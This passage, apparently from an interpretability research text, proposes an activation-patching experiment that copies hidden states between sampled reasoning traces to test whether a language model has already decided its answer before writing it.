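An intervention could test that directly. Sampling often gives two traces for the same question that end in different answers. A researcher could copy a hidden state from one trace into the other well before either names its answer, and let the model continue on its own. If the copied state held a decision that the model uses, the final answer should switch to the first trace's answer more often than it does when the state comes from a third trace that ends in the original answer. The next few words should stay mostly the same, because otherwise the change might have worked through the text. Copying a state just before the model writes its answer should also change the answer. If it doesn't, a null result from earlier copying would be little evidence that the model hadn't yet decided. The test would have to cover several positions, because the rhyme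 experiments showed that a state can be easy to read at one token while the model takes the information it needs from another.
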